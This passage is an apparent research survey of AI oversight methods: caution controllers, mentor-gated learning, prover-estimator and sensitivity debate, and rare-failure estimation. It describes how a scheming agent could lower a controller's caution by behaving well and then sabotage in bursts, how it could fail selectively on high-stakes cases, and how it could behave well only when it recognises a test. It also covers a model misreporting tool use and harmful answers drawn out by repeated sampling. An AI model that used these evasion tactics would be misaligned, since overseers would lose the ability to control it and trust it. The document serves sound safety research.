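At each step a strong agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U(a). One candidate is always a safe baseline a₀, such as doing nothing. Each trusted model i then gives every candidate a score qᵢ(a), and the penalty for an action is

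Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

CCO picks the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ sets the level of caution. The trusted models don't have to agree on what the agent should do, because any departure from their scores for the baseline counts against an action. The formula uses absolute differences, so this holds even if they rate the action as better than the baseline. The penalty is based on Attainable Utility Preservation, which discourages side effects by penalising changes in an agent's ability to achieve other goals.

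Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so CCO learns it with an update rule from conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024. The overseer chooses a target failure rate r. After each action with loss ℓ between 0 and 1, the rule sets

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − r)

where η is a step size. With r = 5% and η = 0.3, each failure raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe actions cancel one failure.

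The guarantee follows almost directly. Adding up the updates over n steps shows that the average loss equals r + (λ_final − λ_start)/(ηn). Let λ̄ be a level of caution at which CCO always picks the baseline. The baseline causes no loss by assumption, so λ falls whenever it is at λ̄ or above and can never exceed λ̄ + η. Therefore

average loss ≤ r + ((λ̄ − λ_start)/η + 1)/n

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary chooses. If losses arrive up to D steps late, the bound increases by only D/n.

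The quality of the trusted models affects λ̄. If the agent's utility advantage over the baseline is at most b, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, then λ = b/κ is enough to block all harm. If the trusted models barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, κ is tiny and the agent may cause many failures before λ is high enough. If they score a harmful action exactly the same as the baseline, no value of λ will block it.

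### What the experiments found

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The low-effort patch was the baseline. Half the time, Sonnet had a secret instruction to insert a security vulnerability suited to the code into the high-effort patch. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch ten times, each time seeing only the issue, the patch and four randomly chosen files from the project.

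| Policy | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| CCO, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rates are close to the targets, but the benefit is small. At the 5% target, CCO solved about seven more issues than the baseline and deployed 15 vulnerable patches. An issue counts as solved if the patch passes the project's tests, even if the patch is vulnerable.

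Hitting the target is also weak evidence that the trusted models can recognise sabotage. The controller learned after each choice whether the patch was vulnerable, and even with poor reviewers it could reach the target by using the baseline more often. An earlier version of the experiment gives a better idea of how well the reviewers did. With a 5% target, the controller stopped 79% of the sabotage attempts but used the baseline for 66% of the issues. With a 20% target, it stopped 33% and used the baseline for 21%.

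CCO adapted well when conditions changed. In one test, the share of sabotaged high-effort patches rose from 20% to 80% for 100 issues and then fell back. With a 5% target, CCO's failure rate during those 100 issues was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. The method also worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, where the failure rate at the 5% target was 7.1% with one reviewer and 4.7% with ten.

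The second set of experiments used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Five Haiku 4.5 reviewers, each responsible for one concern such as honesty or fairness, checked a Sonnet 4.5 player over ten runs of 100 steps. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the unconstrained player had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a 10% target, the violation rate fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced the violation rate from 30% to 8.2% but cut the reward by about a quarter.

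### Why a long-run average is not enough

CCO's guarantee bounds an average, so failures can cluster. With a 5% target, the 500 failures allowed in 10,000 actions could all fall on the most important actions. CCO also uses a single λ for all actions, so safe behaviour on routine work makes it less cautious about access changes.

An agent can exploit this by behaving well for a while. Under the basic update rule, 10,000 safe actions lower λ by 150, and raising it back would take more than 500 failures. The SWE-bench experiments kept λ at zero or above, which limits the damage. If an agent waits until λ is zero, and CCO blocks its harmful actions only once λ reaches 3, the agent can cause 11 failures in a row. After that, it can cause about one failure in every 20 actions.

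Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, and they see CCO as a complement to monitoring individual actions. An overseer could run a separate controller for high-stakes actions, but that controller would still need some of those actions to fail in order to learn.

### Asking for help when errors cannot be undone

If a single failure is unacceptable, the system has to learn what is safe without trial and error. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that sees a situation in each round and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the learner never observes this probability.

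The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each round. A 0.01% risk per round leaves a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's, and require it to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. Ordinary regret bounds require only the average regret per round to approach zero.

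Applying advice about one situation to another also requires an assumption, called local generalisation. It means that if the learner is in situation x and uses the mentor's action for a similar situation x′, the risk rises by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the learner asks the mentor in a shrinking fraction of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, and the learner has asked in very few sections. It guesses wrong about half the time, and each wrong guess adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1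 in 40,000. The chance of finishing the million rounds without a catastrophe is then about 1 in 270,000.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner. If the adversary can only choose probability distributions that are not too concentrated, finite VC dimension is enough, which is a weaker requirement. VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

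The algorithm runs a standard online learning method over the candidate policies, asking for help at random in a small fraction of rounds to keep learning. This limits the number of mistakes. To limit the harm from each mistake, the algorithm also checks before acting whether the mentor has ever chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not. If n numbers describe a situation, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests for help grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

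Ignoring constants and logarithms, with n = 1 and a million rounds, the learner makes about 100 mistakes that each add a risk of about 0.0001, for a total regret of about 0.01. It asks for help about 100,000 times. With n = 10, the regret is about 0.5 and the learner asks for help about 720,000 times. The method is therefore practical only if a few numbers are enough to tell when advice carries over.

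That condition is demanding for AI oversight. Changing one character in a permissions file can turn a harmless action into a disaster, so textual similarity is a poor guide to harm. An overseer could use the algorithm as a gate, where the situation is the agent's proposed action, the choices are "pass" and "block", and the mentor is a human reviewer. The algorithm has to run in a trusted program, because a misaligned agent could decline to ask the reviewer.

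The mentor must be available before the action happens, follow a fixed policy and almost never cause a catastrophe. The theorem guarantees only that the learner will be nearly as safe as the mentor, so a reviewer who misses a subtle backdoor will teach the gate to pass it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no sufficiently safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid that application.

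## How is indistinguishability used in debate between AI systems?

A human reviewer can only catch bad actions that they can judge. Debate is a way to extend human judgement to harder cases. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in short statements, after which a human decides which gave the most true and useful information.

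*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates this with a large code change. One AI system writes the change and the other reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a library call. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The human only has to check the version number.

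In theory, debates that narrow down like this can settle a very large class of problems, but the original proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that this weakness appeared when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a practical amount of time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into the subclaims that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these subclaims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which one to challenge. Whichever it picks, the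 dishonest debater splits the range again. An honest debater who could always choose correctly would be able to factor the number.

The judge can't just reject every argument that one side calls flawed, because a dishonest debater can call a correct proof flawed too. Spot checks don't help much either, because almost every step checked in an obfuscated proof will be right.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to recognise the factoring trick, but they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying. In these versions, the debater supports its answer with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has a lot of plausible false claims to argue from, and neither debater knows which are false. A system that deliberately failed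 on chosen questions could defend its wrong answers this way.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in an earlier protocol by making the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a human to judge any step. Doing so loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### The prover-estimator protocol

In the newer protocol, one system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and doesn't have to find a mistake.

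The debate has d rounds, numbered from d down to 1, followed by a human check. The payments depend on a number ρ ≥ 1, which describes how much errors can grow from one level of the argument to the next.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A trusted program draws a yes or no with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
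2. In round k, the prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim, p_k, is too low (s = 1), too high (s = −1) or about right (s = 0). It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their answers depend on one another. The trusted program draws a set of answers from these probabilities, and a fixed rule determines whether they make the current claim true (v = 1) or false (v = 0).
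4. The prover earns s·(v − p_k)/ρ^k.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.
6. After the last split, a human judges the claim that remains. The prover again says which way the estimator is wrong, and earns s·(v − p_0), where v is now the human's answer.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. Suppose the estimator assigned 70% to "this change is harmless", and the prover says that is too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%, the prover earns 0.2/ρ^k on average. If they also imply 70%, the prover earns nothing on average, whichever direction it names. The estimator therefore has to stay consistent between rounds and agree with the human at the end, and the prover gains only if it can predict which way the estimator is wrong.

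### One false subclaim that nobody can locate

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into eight subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither system can do better than guess which one. For RSA-2048, the prover could divide the possible factors up to the number's square root into eight ranges that are equally likely to contain the smaller prime factor.

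The estimator can say that exactly one of the eight is false, with equal probability for each. It then gives every subclaim a 7/8 chance of being true, and the main claim no chance at all. The prover picks a subclaim and says that 7/8 is too low. Seven times out of eight the subclaim is true and, before scaling by ρ, the prover would gain 1/8. One time out of eight it is false, and the prover would lose 7/8. The average is

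7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0

Saying "too high" also averages zero. If the prover splits the chosen subclaim into eight more ranges, the estimator divides the remaining doubt equally among them, so each gets 1/64. With q subclaims per split, the doubt about each is 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two. The obfuscation doesn't help the prover, even though nobody has found the factor.

### Why honest arguments must be stable

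An estimator can use the same tactic against a correct argument. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, all of them right and all of them necessary. A dishonest estimator can claim that one step, chosen at random, is wrong. It then gives each step a 99% probability of being right, but gives the conclusion 0%. The prover can expose an error of only one percentage point in any one step.

The protocol therefore needs arguments that still hold when a few steps fail. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most e, the probability it implies for the conclusion is off by at most ρe. The 100-step proof is only 100-stable. But suppose a majority vote among many subclaims decides the conclusion, and two-thirds of them are true. At least a quarter of the true ones would have to become false to reverse the result. If the estimator's probability for each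 subclaim is off by at most e, the estimator reverses the vote with probability at most 4e, so ρ is 4.

The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in July 2026. The original definition measured errors in each subclaim's probability given the answers already drawn, and required the error in the conclusion to be smaller than those errors. A dishonest estimator can violate this requirement even in a vote among many subclaims, which seems to satisfy it because independent mistakes rarely coincide. The estimator can make its mistakes coincide, for example by marking every subclaim false at once with a probability of 1%. The conclusion's probability is then off by one percentage point, the same as each subclaim's. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability, allows for any correlation between errors, and lets the error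 grow by a factor of ρ.

Finding stable arguments is a separate problem. The first version suggested a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, but warned that the protocol can't check whether they are independent. UK AISI lists this as an open problem. An AI system could present many pieces of evidence that all come from one source, and human judges share biases.

### What the theorems guarantee

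Completeness is one of the main theorem's two parts. It means that an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, if the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable in every round.

The proof is short. Let e_k be the estimator's error on the claim in round k. The honest prover always names the right direction and picks the subclaim with the largest error, e_(k−1). Stability limits the error that the subclaims imply for the current claim to ρ·e_(k−1), so round k earns the prover at least

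(e_k − ρ·e_(k−1))/ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1)

Summing over the rounds cancels the middle terms and leaves e_d/ρ^d − e_0. The human check adds e_0, and the opening draw adds (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1). The total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and it is higher if the estimator's opening probability was wrong. The payments grow by a factor of ρ each round so that the estimator later loses at least as much as it gains by lying early.

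Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every prover strategy there is an estimator, with a limited amount of extra computing power, that keeps the prover's average payoff at or below

(fraction of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as the designer likes, at a price. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. If no stable argument exists, an honest prover may fail to win, which makes the protocol less useful, but a dishonest one still can't profit from wrong answers.

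### An estimator that the prover can't fault

In the soundness proof, the estimator's probabilities only have to be outcome indistinguishable from the true answers, which means that no test in a chosen class can tell the two apart. The tests are small programs that can read the estimator's probabilities and call the prover. The prover's choices of subclaim and direction amount to such tests, so if no test has a gap above δ, the prover can gain at most 2δ per round, besides what it gains from the opening draw.

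The proof builds the estimator with online gradient descent, which adjusts a set of numbers in small steps to reduce a loss that may change at every step. The proof fixes the prover's strategy and starts by giving all 2^q combinations of subclaim answers equal probability. Each step then finds a test with a gap of at least δ and shifts the probabilities to reduce that gap, until no such test exists. This procedure is much like the algorithm of Dwork and colleagues.

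The number of steps is limited because online gradient descent has low regret. Let the loss at each step be the gap that the test found. The true answers would have no loss, while the estimator's loss is at least δ at every step, so its average regret is at least δ. But average regret after T steps is at most a constant times √(2^q/T), so T can be at most a constant times 2^q/δ².

Nobody can run this procedure, because finding such a test requires the true answers, which may be infeasible to compute. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. UK AISI thinks building one this way probably requires exponential time, and asks researchers to prove this or to find assumptions that allow a faster method. In practice, training would have to find the estimator, and the theorem doesn't show that training will succeed.

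The estimator may also be very large. Ignoring constants, the bound on its size is

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²

where n is the length of the question. One factor of 2^q comes from the number of steps, another from adjusting 2^q probabilities at each step, and the third from writing out the whole distribution. The part that depends on q is 16,384 for four subclaims per round and about 134 million for eight, so the prover has to split each claim into very few parts. A small η adds to the cost. With ρ = 2, three rounds and the value of η that the theorem below requires for a 1% allowance, d²/η² is about 23 million. A debate with eight subclaims per round and three rounds has only 512 claims at the lowest level, and it would be far cheaper to check them all. The theoretical saving appears only for much longer arguments, and only if ρ is small compared with q. UK AISI's open questions include whether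 any of these factors can be removed.

### Where the remaining errors fall

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use both parts of the theorem to show that training should lead to a prover that answers at least a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is an allowance in the theorem's conditions. This holds in every equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. To approximate this order in training, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The maximum error rate of 5ε includes 2ε for questions where the prover can't answer the subclaims or has no stable argument, ε for imperfect indistinguishability, and 2ε for training that stops slightly short of equilibrium.

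This is again only an average, so it doesn't prevent targeted failures. With ε = 0.02%, the answers to all 500 high-stakes questions in a million may be wrong. If the prover lies on only those 500, it gives up about 0.05% of its honest payoff, which is within the allowances. Limiting the high-stakes errors to five would require an ε 200 times smaller, making the bound on the estimator's size 40,000 times larger.

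An overseer who can recognise high-stakes questions, or generate realistic ones, can take the easier option of making them half of the questions in training. The same theorem then limits the error rate on high-stakes questions to 10ε, as long as its conditions hold for the new mix.

The earlier bound on failures within a recognisable group, εh + δ, doesn't apply to the prover's answers. It assumes a low forecast of failure on every action, whereas indistinguishability in debate only stops the prover from profiting from mistakes in the estimator's forecasts. The estimator could still be used as a monitor, since its opening probability implies how likely the prover's answer is to be wrong. If the test class included a rule for high-stakes questions, those forecasts would be about right on average within that group. But the equilibrium theorem concerns only the prover's answers, so it doesn't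 guarantee that the trained estimator will have this property.

### A guarantee for each question

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), avoids the average. It uses the same kind of stable argument but no probability estimates. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and gives a definite answer to each. Its opponent then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it until a human can check the answer.

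Suppose the prover argues that most published studies support a claim because two-thirds of them do. If most do not, at least a sixth of all the studies must be misreported, which is a quarter of those listed as supportive. A study picked at random from that list therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being misreported. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single misreported study could reverse the result. The opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so it can reject the argument as too sensitive.

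In general, the opponent sets its odds so that, if a set of errors is large enough to change the conclusion, it picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, a wrong answer therefore has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of being exposed. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, and 300 separate debates on the same question would expose a wrong answer about 99% of the time. By comparison, if each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

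This protects much better against targeted failures because the guarantee applies to each question separately. A prover can't make up for a lie about access rights by being honest about a thousand routine questions. The overseer can also run more debates on the questions that matter most. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training easier. The opponent doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, so a trusted program might be able to play that role.

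The number of questions put to humans can't be reduced much under the same assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can only ask humans questions, without using knowledge of how they reach their answers, needs on the order of ρ^d questions to expose a wrong answer reliably. Fragile arguments therefore remain a problem. If one character in a permissions file decides whether a change is safe, there may be no stable argument that the change is safe, and the overseer has to reject it or check it another way.

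Using one AI system instead of two doesn't remove this restriction. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They design proofs in which a single untrusted system convinces a much weaker checker. One approach also needs the conclusion to hold even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, so that the checker can rely on spot checks. The other requires the source of answers to have a simple algebraic structure, which is hard to imagine human judgement having.

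All the debate protocols here also assume that the human is right at the last step. Replacing the human with a cheaper AI judge may make that step less reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped only the human judges correct their judgments.

### Honest mistakes

Debate cannot establish a correct answer to some questions, and for these the prover-estimator theorems guarantee nothing useful about what the prover will say. UK AISI therefore wants a definition of honesty weaker than correctness, so that debate would at least return the system's best guess. Its first proposal is that small circuits with access to the prover's abilities should be "at most O(ε) better than chance" at telling correct runs of the argument from incorrect ones. The system may then make mistakes, but neither it nor a simple program that uses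 it can tell where they are. ARC's principle of unpredictable errors is similar.

If researchers could prove that training produces honesty in this sense, the proof would be especially useful against targeted failures. A system that chooses where to fail must be able to recognise those cases, so a small circuit that calls the system may be able to recognise them too. The overseer wouldn't need to identify the right group of cases in advance, because the tests would use the system's own ability to recognise them.

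How much protection this gives depends on how "better than chance" is measured, which UK AISI's informal wording doesn't specify. Suppose 1,000 runs in a million are incorrect, including all 500 high-stakes ones, and a test labels exactly the high-stakes runs as incorrect. The test is right 99.95% of the time. Always guessing "correct" is right 99.9% of the time, so the improvement is only 0.05 percentage points, which a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points would allow. But if the test is judged on an equal mix of correct and incorrect runs, it is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the system would clearly fail the definition.

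UK AISI also hopes that honesty will need less stability than correctness. Most real arguments have at least one fragile step, such as the initial interpretation of the question. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes at these steps to do less harm than deliberate ones, and asks researchers to formalise the idea that deliberate mistakes can be ruled out under weaker conditions.

### Bayesian oversight

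UK AISI suggests a similar goal for oversight based on Bayesian reasoning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would weigh many possible explanations of the data instead of committing to one, favouring those that are simple and fit the evidence. The resulting probabilities are called the posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the proposal, a system trained to approximate the posterior without any reward for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail uses the predictions to block outputs that are too likely to cause harm.

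Computing the posterior exactly is usually infeasible. A model with only 30 unknown yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible combinations, and each new fact doubles that number. UK AISI therefore suggests that formal results should aim for predictions that are outcome indistinguishable from the true posterior.

Such a result would fill a gap in the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and how rare such predictors are. But their argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors, and in a high-stakes case one error is enough to cause harm. With indistinguishability, the average forecast of harm in any group that the tests can identify would be within δ/h of the posterior's average, where h is the group's mass. The predictor could then not underestimate the average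 danger of such a group of high-stakes actions by more than δ/h, although this bound is weak if the group is very rare.

The predictor would be difficult to test because nobody can compute the posterior to compare it with. If the starting assumptions are easy to simulate, an overseer could use them to generate many imaginary worlds, each with some evidence and an outcome. Given the evidence, each outcome follows the posterior exactly, so these worlds would provide the records the tests need. This would check the predictor on average over simulated evidence, not specifically on the evidence it has in deployment. The posterior may also be a poor guide to the real world. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior, so even a perfect approximation could give a hazard a low probability if the data contain no sign of it.

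## What happens when the dangerous cases are very rare?

Most of the guarantees so far allow a small amount of error, so every case in a rare enough group can fail without violating them. Suppose only 50 of an agent's 1,000,000 actions are high-stakes. With ε = 0.1% and δ = 0.0001, the outcome indistinguishability bound of εh + δ allows about 100 failures, so all 50 high-stakes actions can fail. The threshold rule's bound, τ + α/P(S, passed), also exceeds 100% when α and P(S, passed) are both 0.0001.

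Subsequence regret does better, because its bound of 2√(n ln K) shrinks as the number of selected rounds, n, falls. But √n shrinks more slowly than n, so with 1,000 experts the bound exceeds n, and therefore guarantees nothing, whenever n is below 28. For a single round, it allows five errors. The table uses τ = 0.1% and assumes that the threshold rule passes every high-stakes action.

| High-stakes actions per million | Failure rate allowed by indistinguishability or the threshold rule | Error rate above the best expert's allowed by the regret bound |
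|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.1% | 7% |
| 500 | 20.1% | 24% |
| 100 | no limit | 53% |
| 50 | no limit | 74% |
| 5 | no limit | no limit |

Methods that examine each case separately, such as repeated debates on one question or asking a mentor before acting, avoid this problem, but they need a reliable human judgement in time for each decision that matters.

### How many clean cases are enough

A rare group provides little evidence, so a better algorithm would not help much. If the true failure rate in a group is p, the chance that n independent cases from it all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n cases without a failure, an overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

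If all 50 high-stakes actions succeed, the overseer can rule out only failure rates above 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 high-stakes actions with no failures. If only 1 in 100,000 actions is high-stakes, the overseer would need about 3 billion random actions to find that many. Even that failure rate may be too high, since an agent that fails on 1 in 10,000 high-stakes actions has a 63% chance of failing at least once if it takes 10,000 of them.

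Even a very large sample can miss a rare failure. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model write one instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

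Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a bigger sample would not remove. Their median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but their worst one for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, and later observed 35.2.

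### Weighting tests by stakes

An overseer can use a tighter tolerance where failures do more harm. One way is to multiply the error on a high-stakes group S by a weight W and require

|E[ W · 1[x in S] · (p(x) − y) ]| ≤ α

With W = 1,000 and α = 0.0001, the unweighted error on S is at most one in ten million, or 0.1 failures per million actions. If the monitor also predicts an average risk of 0.1% for the 50 high-stakes actions, the bound allows 0.15 expected failures among them, compared with 100 before. Tests on ordinary groups keep the looser tolerance.

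It is hard to verify that a monitor meets this standard. In a sample of a million actions, one high-stakes failure moves the weighted average by 0.001, ten times the tolerance. A sample of that size with no such failures is still compatible with a true rate of up to three per million actions. The overseer can use the weight to decide where to look for evidence, but would need about 30 million randomly sampled actions without a high-stakes failure to show that the rate is below 0.1 per million.

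The overseer also has to set the weights before the outcomes are known. If it gives a dangerous action a low weight because the action looks routine, an attacker can exploit the looser tolerance for that action.

### Collecting more of the dangerous cases

If a trusted rule picks out the high-stakes actions, the overseer in the example above has to label only 30,000 actions instead of 3 billion. But high-stakes actions are still just as rare, so an agent that takes 50 of them per million actions would have to act 600 million times to produce 30,000.

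When the overseer can generate cases, it can search for the ones that cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models' errors on variations of school maths problems cluster on a small set of inputs. Its method learns to sample those inputs more often, then weights the failures to correct for the oversampling. If it picks a problem 100 times as often as the original distribution would, a failure on that problem counts as 1/100 of a failure. The method estimates failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. At a rate of 0.01%, sampling from the original distribution would need about 100 million cases for the same precision.

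The same correction works for a model's possible answers to one question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models trained to refuse harmful requests, using 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, using its most likely wording. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

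To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those harmful answers. The estimate for the original is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They can measure rates of this size with about 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling. But harmless rewording of a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request is a poor guide to the risk in deployment.

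An overseer without access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, and generate variations whose responses are at least as extreme. They then repeat the process with a higher bar. If one in ten prompts at each stage clears the next bar, the probability that a random prompt clears four bars is 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so they warn against treating the results as deployment rates.

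This approach works because answers can be somewhat too long before they are extremely long. But if a model behaves perfectly until it receives one exact trigger, the search has no intermediate stages to follow.

An overseer can also get more data from synthetic cases, for example by building a fake company network and giving the agent thousands of chances to misuse access rights. Such tests are good at revealing mistakes, but a model that recognises them can behave well only while it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled traditional evaluations, made up mostly of synthetic examples, as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real traffic and 5.1% for simulated deployments. If a model might be choosing when to fail, good behaviour on recognisable tests is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well in deployment.

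More realistic simulations are possible. OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents, using a language model to imitate the responses of software tools. Once the imitator had access to the original session and a copy of the code, the simulated sessions passed as real 49.5% of the time to another program that tried to tell the two apart, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, because these simulations start from real sessions, they contain few high-stakes situations unless the overseer adds them, and a model might notice each addition.

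### When the mix of cases changes

A group that is rare in testing may be common in deployment because people use the system differently or because an attacker keeps sending the same kind of request. In 2022, Kim, Kern and colleagues showed that the monitor's test class can protect against some of these changes, a property they called universal adaptability.

Let r(x) be the frequency of case x in deployment divided by its frequency in testing. If each case has the same chance of failure in both settings, then

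E_deployment[p(x) − y] = E_testing[ r(x) · (p(x) − y) ]

The right side is a multiaccuracy test with r in place of a group. So if the test class contains r, the monitor's average prediction stays about right in deployment, even if nobody knew in advance how the mix would change. According to *HappyMap* (2023), if the class doesn't contain r, the estimate is still competitive with the best correction in the class.

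The allowed error grows with the ratio. If the tolerance α applies to tests with values between 0 and 1, and r can be as large as R, the error in deployment can reach Rα. Suppose high-stakes actions rise from 50 in a million to 1 in 100. For these actions r is 200, so with α = 0.0001 the monitor's average prediction can be wrong by two percentage points, which is 20 times the original failure rate. If an attacker sends only high-stakes actions, r is 20,000 and the permitted error is 200%. This is the same problem as in the table, because calibration after a complete shift to one group is calibration within that group.

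*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) proves a version in which the error grows more slowly. Its algorithm measures each violation relative to the size of the test, and the error grows in proportion to the root mean square of r over the test data instead of its maximum. For the two shifts above, the root mean square is about 1.7 and 141. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.0001 then allows errors of about 0.02 and 1.4 percentage points. But this tolerance is much harder to verify. With N cases, sampling noise in such a measurement can be about 1/√N, so the overseer might need 100 million cases, about 5,000 of them high-stakes.

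No version covers a kind of case that never occurred in testing, because r is infinite there. The equation also fails if the same case has a different chance of failure in deployment than in testing, as it would if a model behaved well only while it believed it was being tested. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to changes of this kind. The test class must then contain ratios that depend on both cases and outcomes, so the overseer has to allow for changes in the model's behaviour as well as its inputs.

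### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

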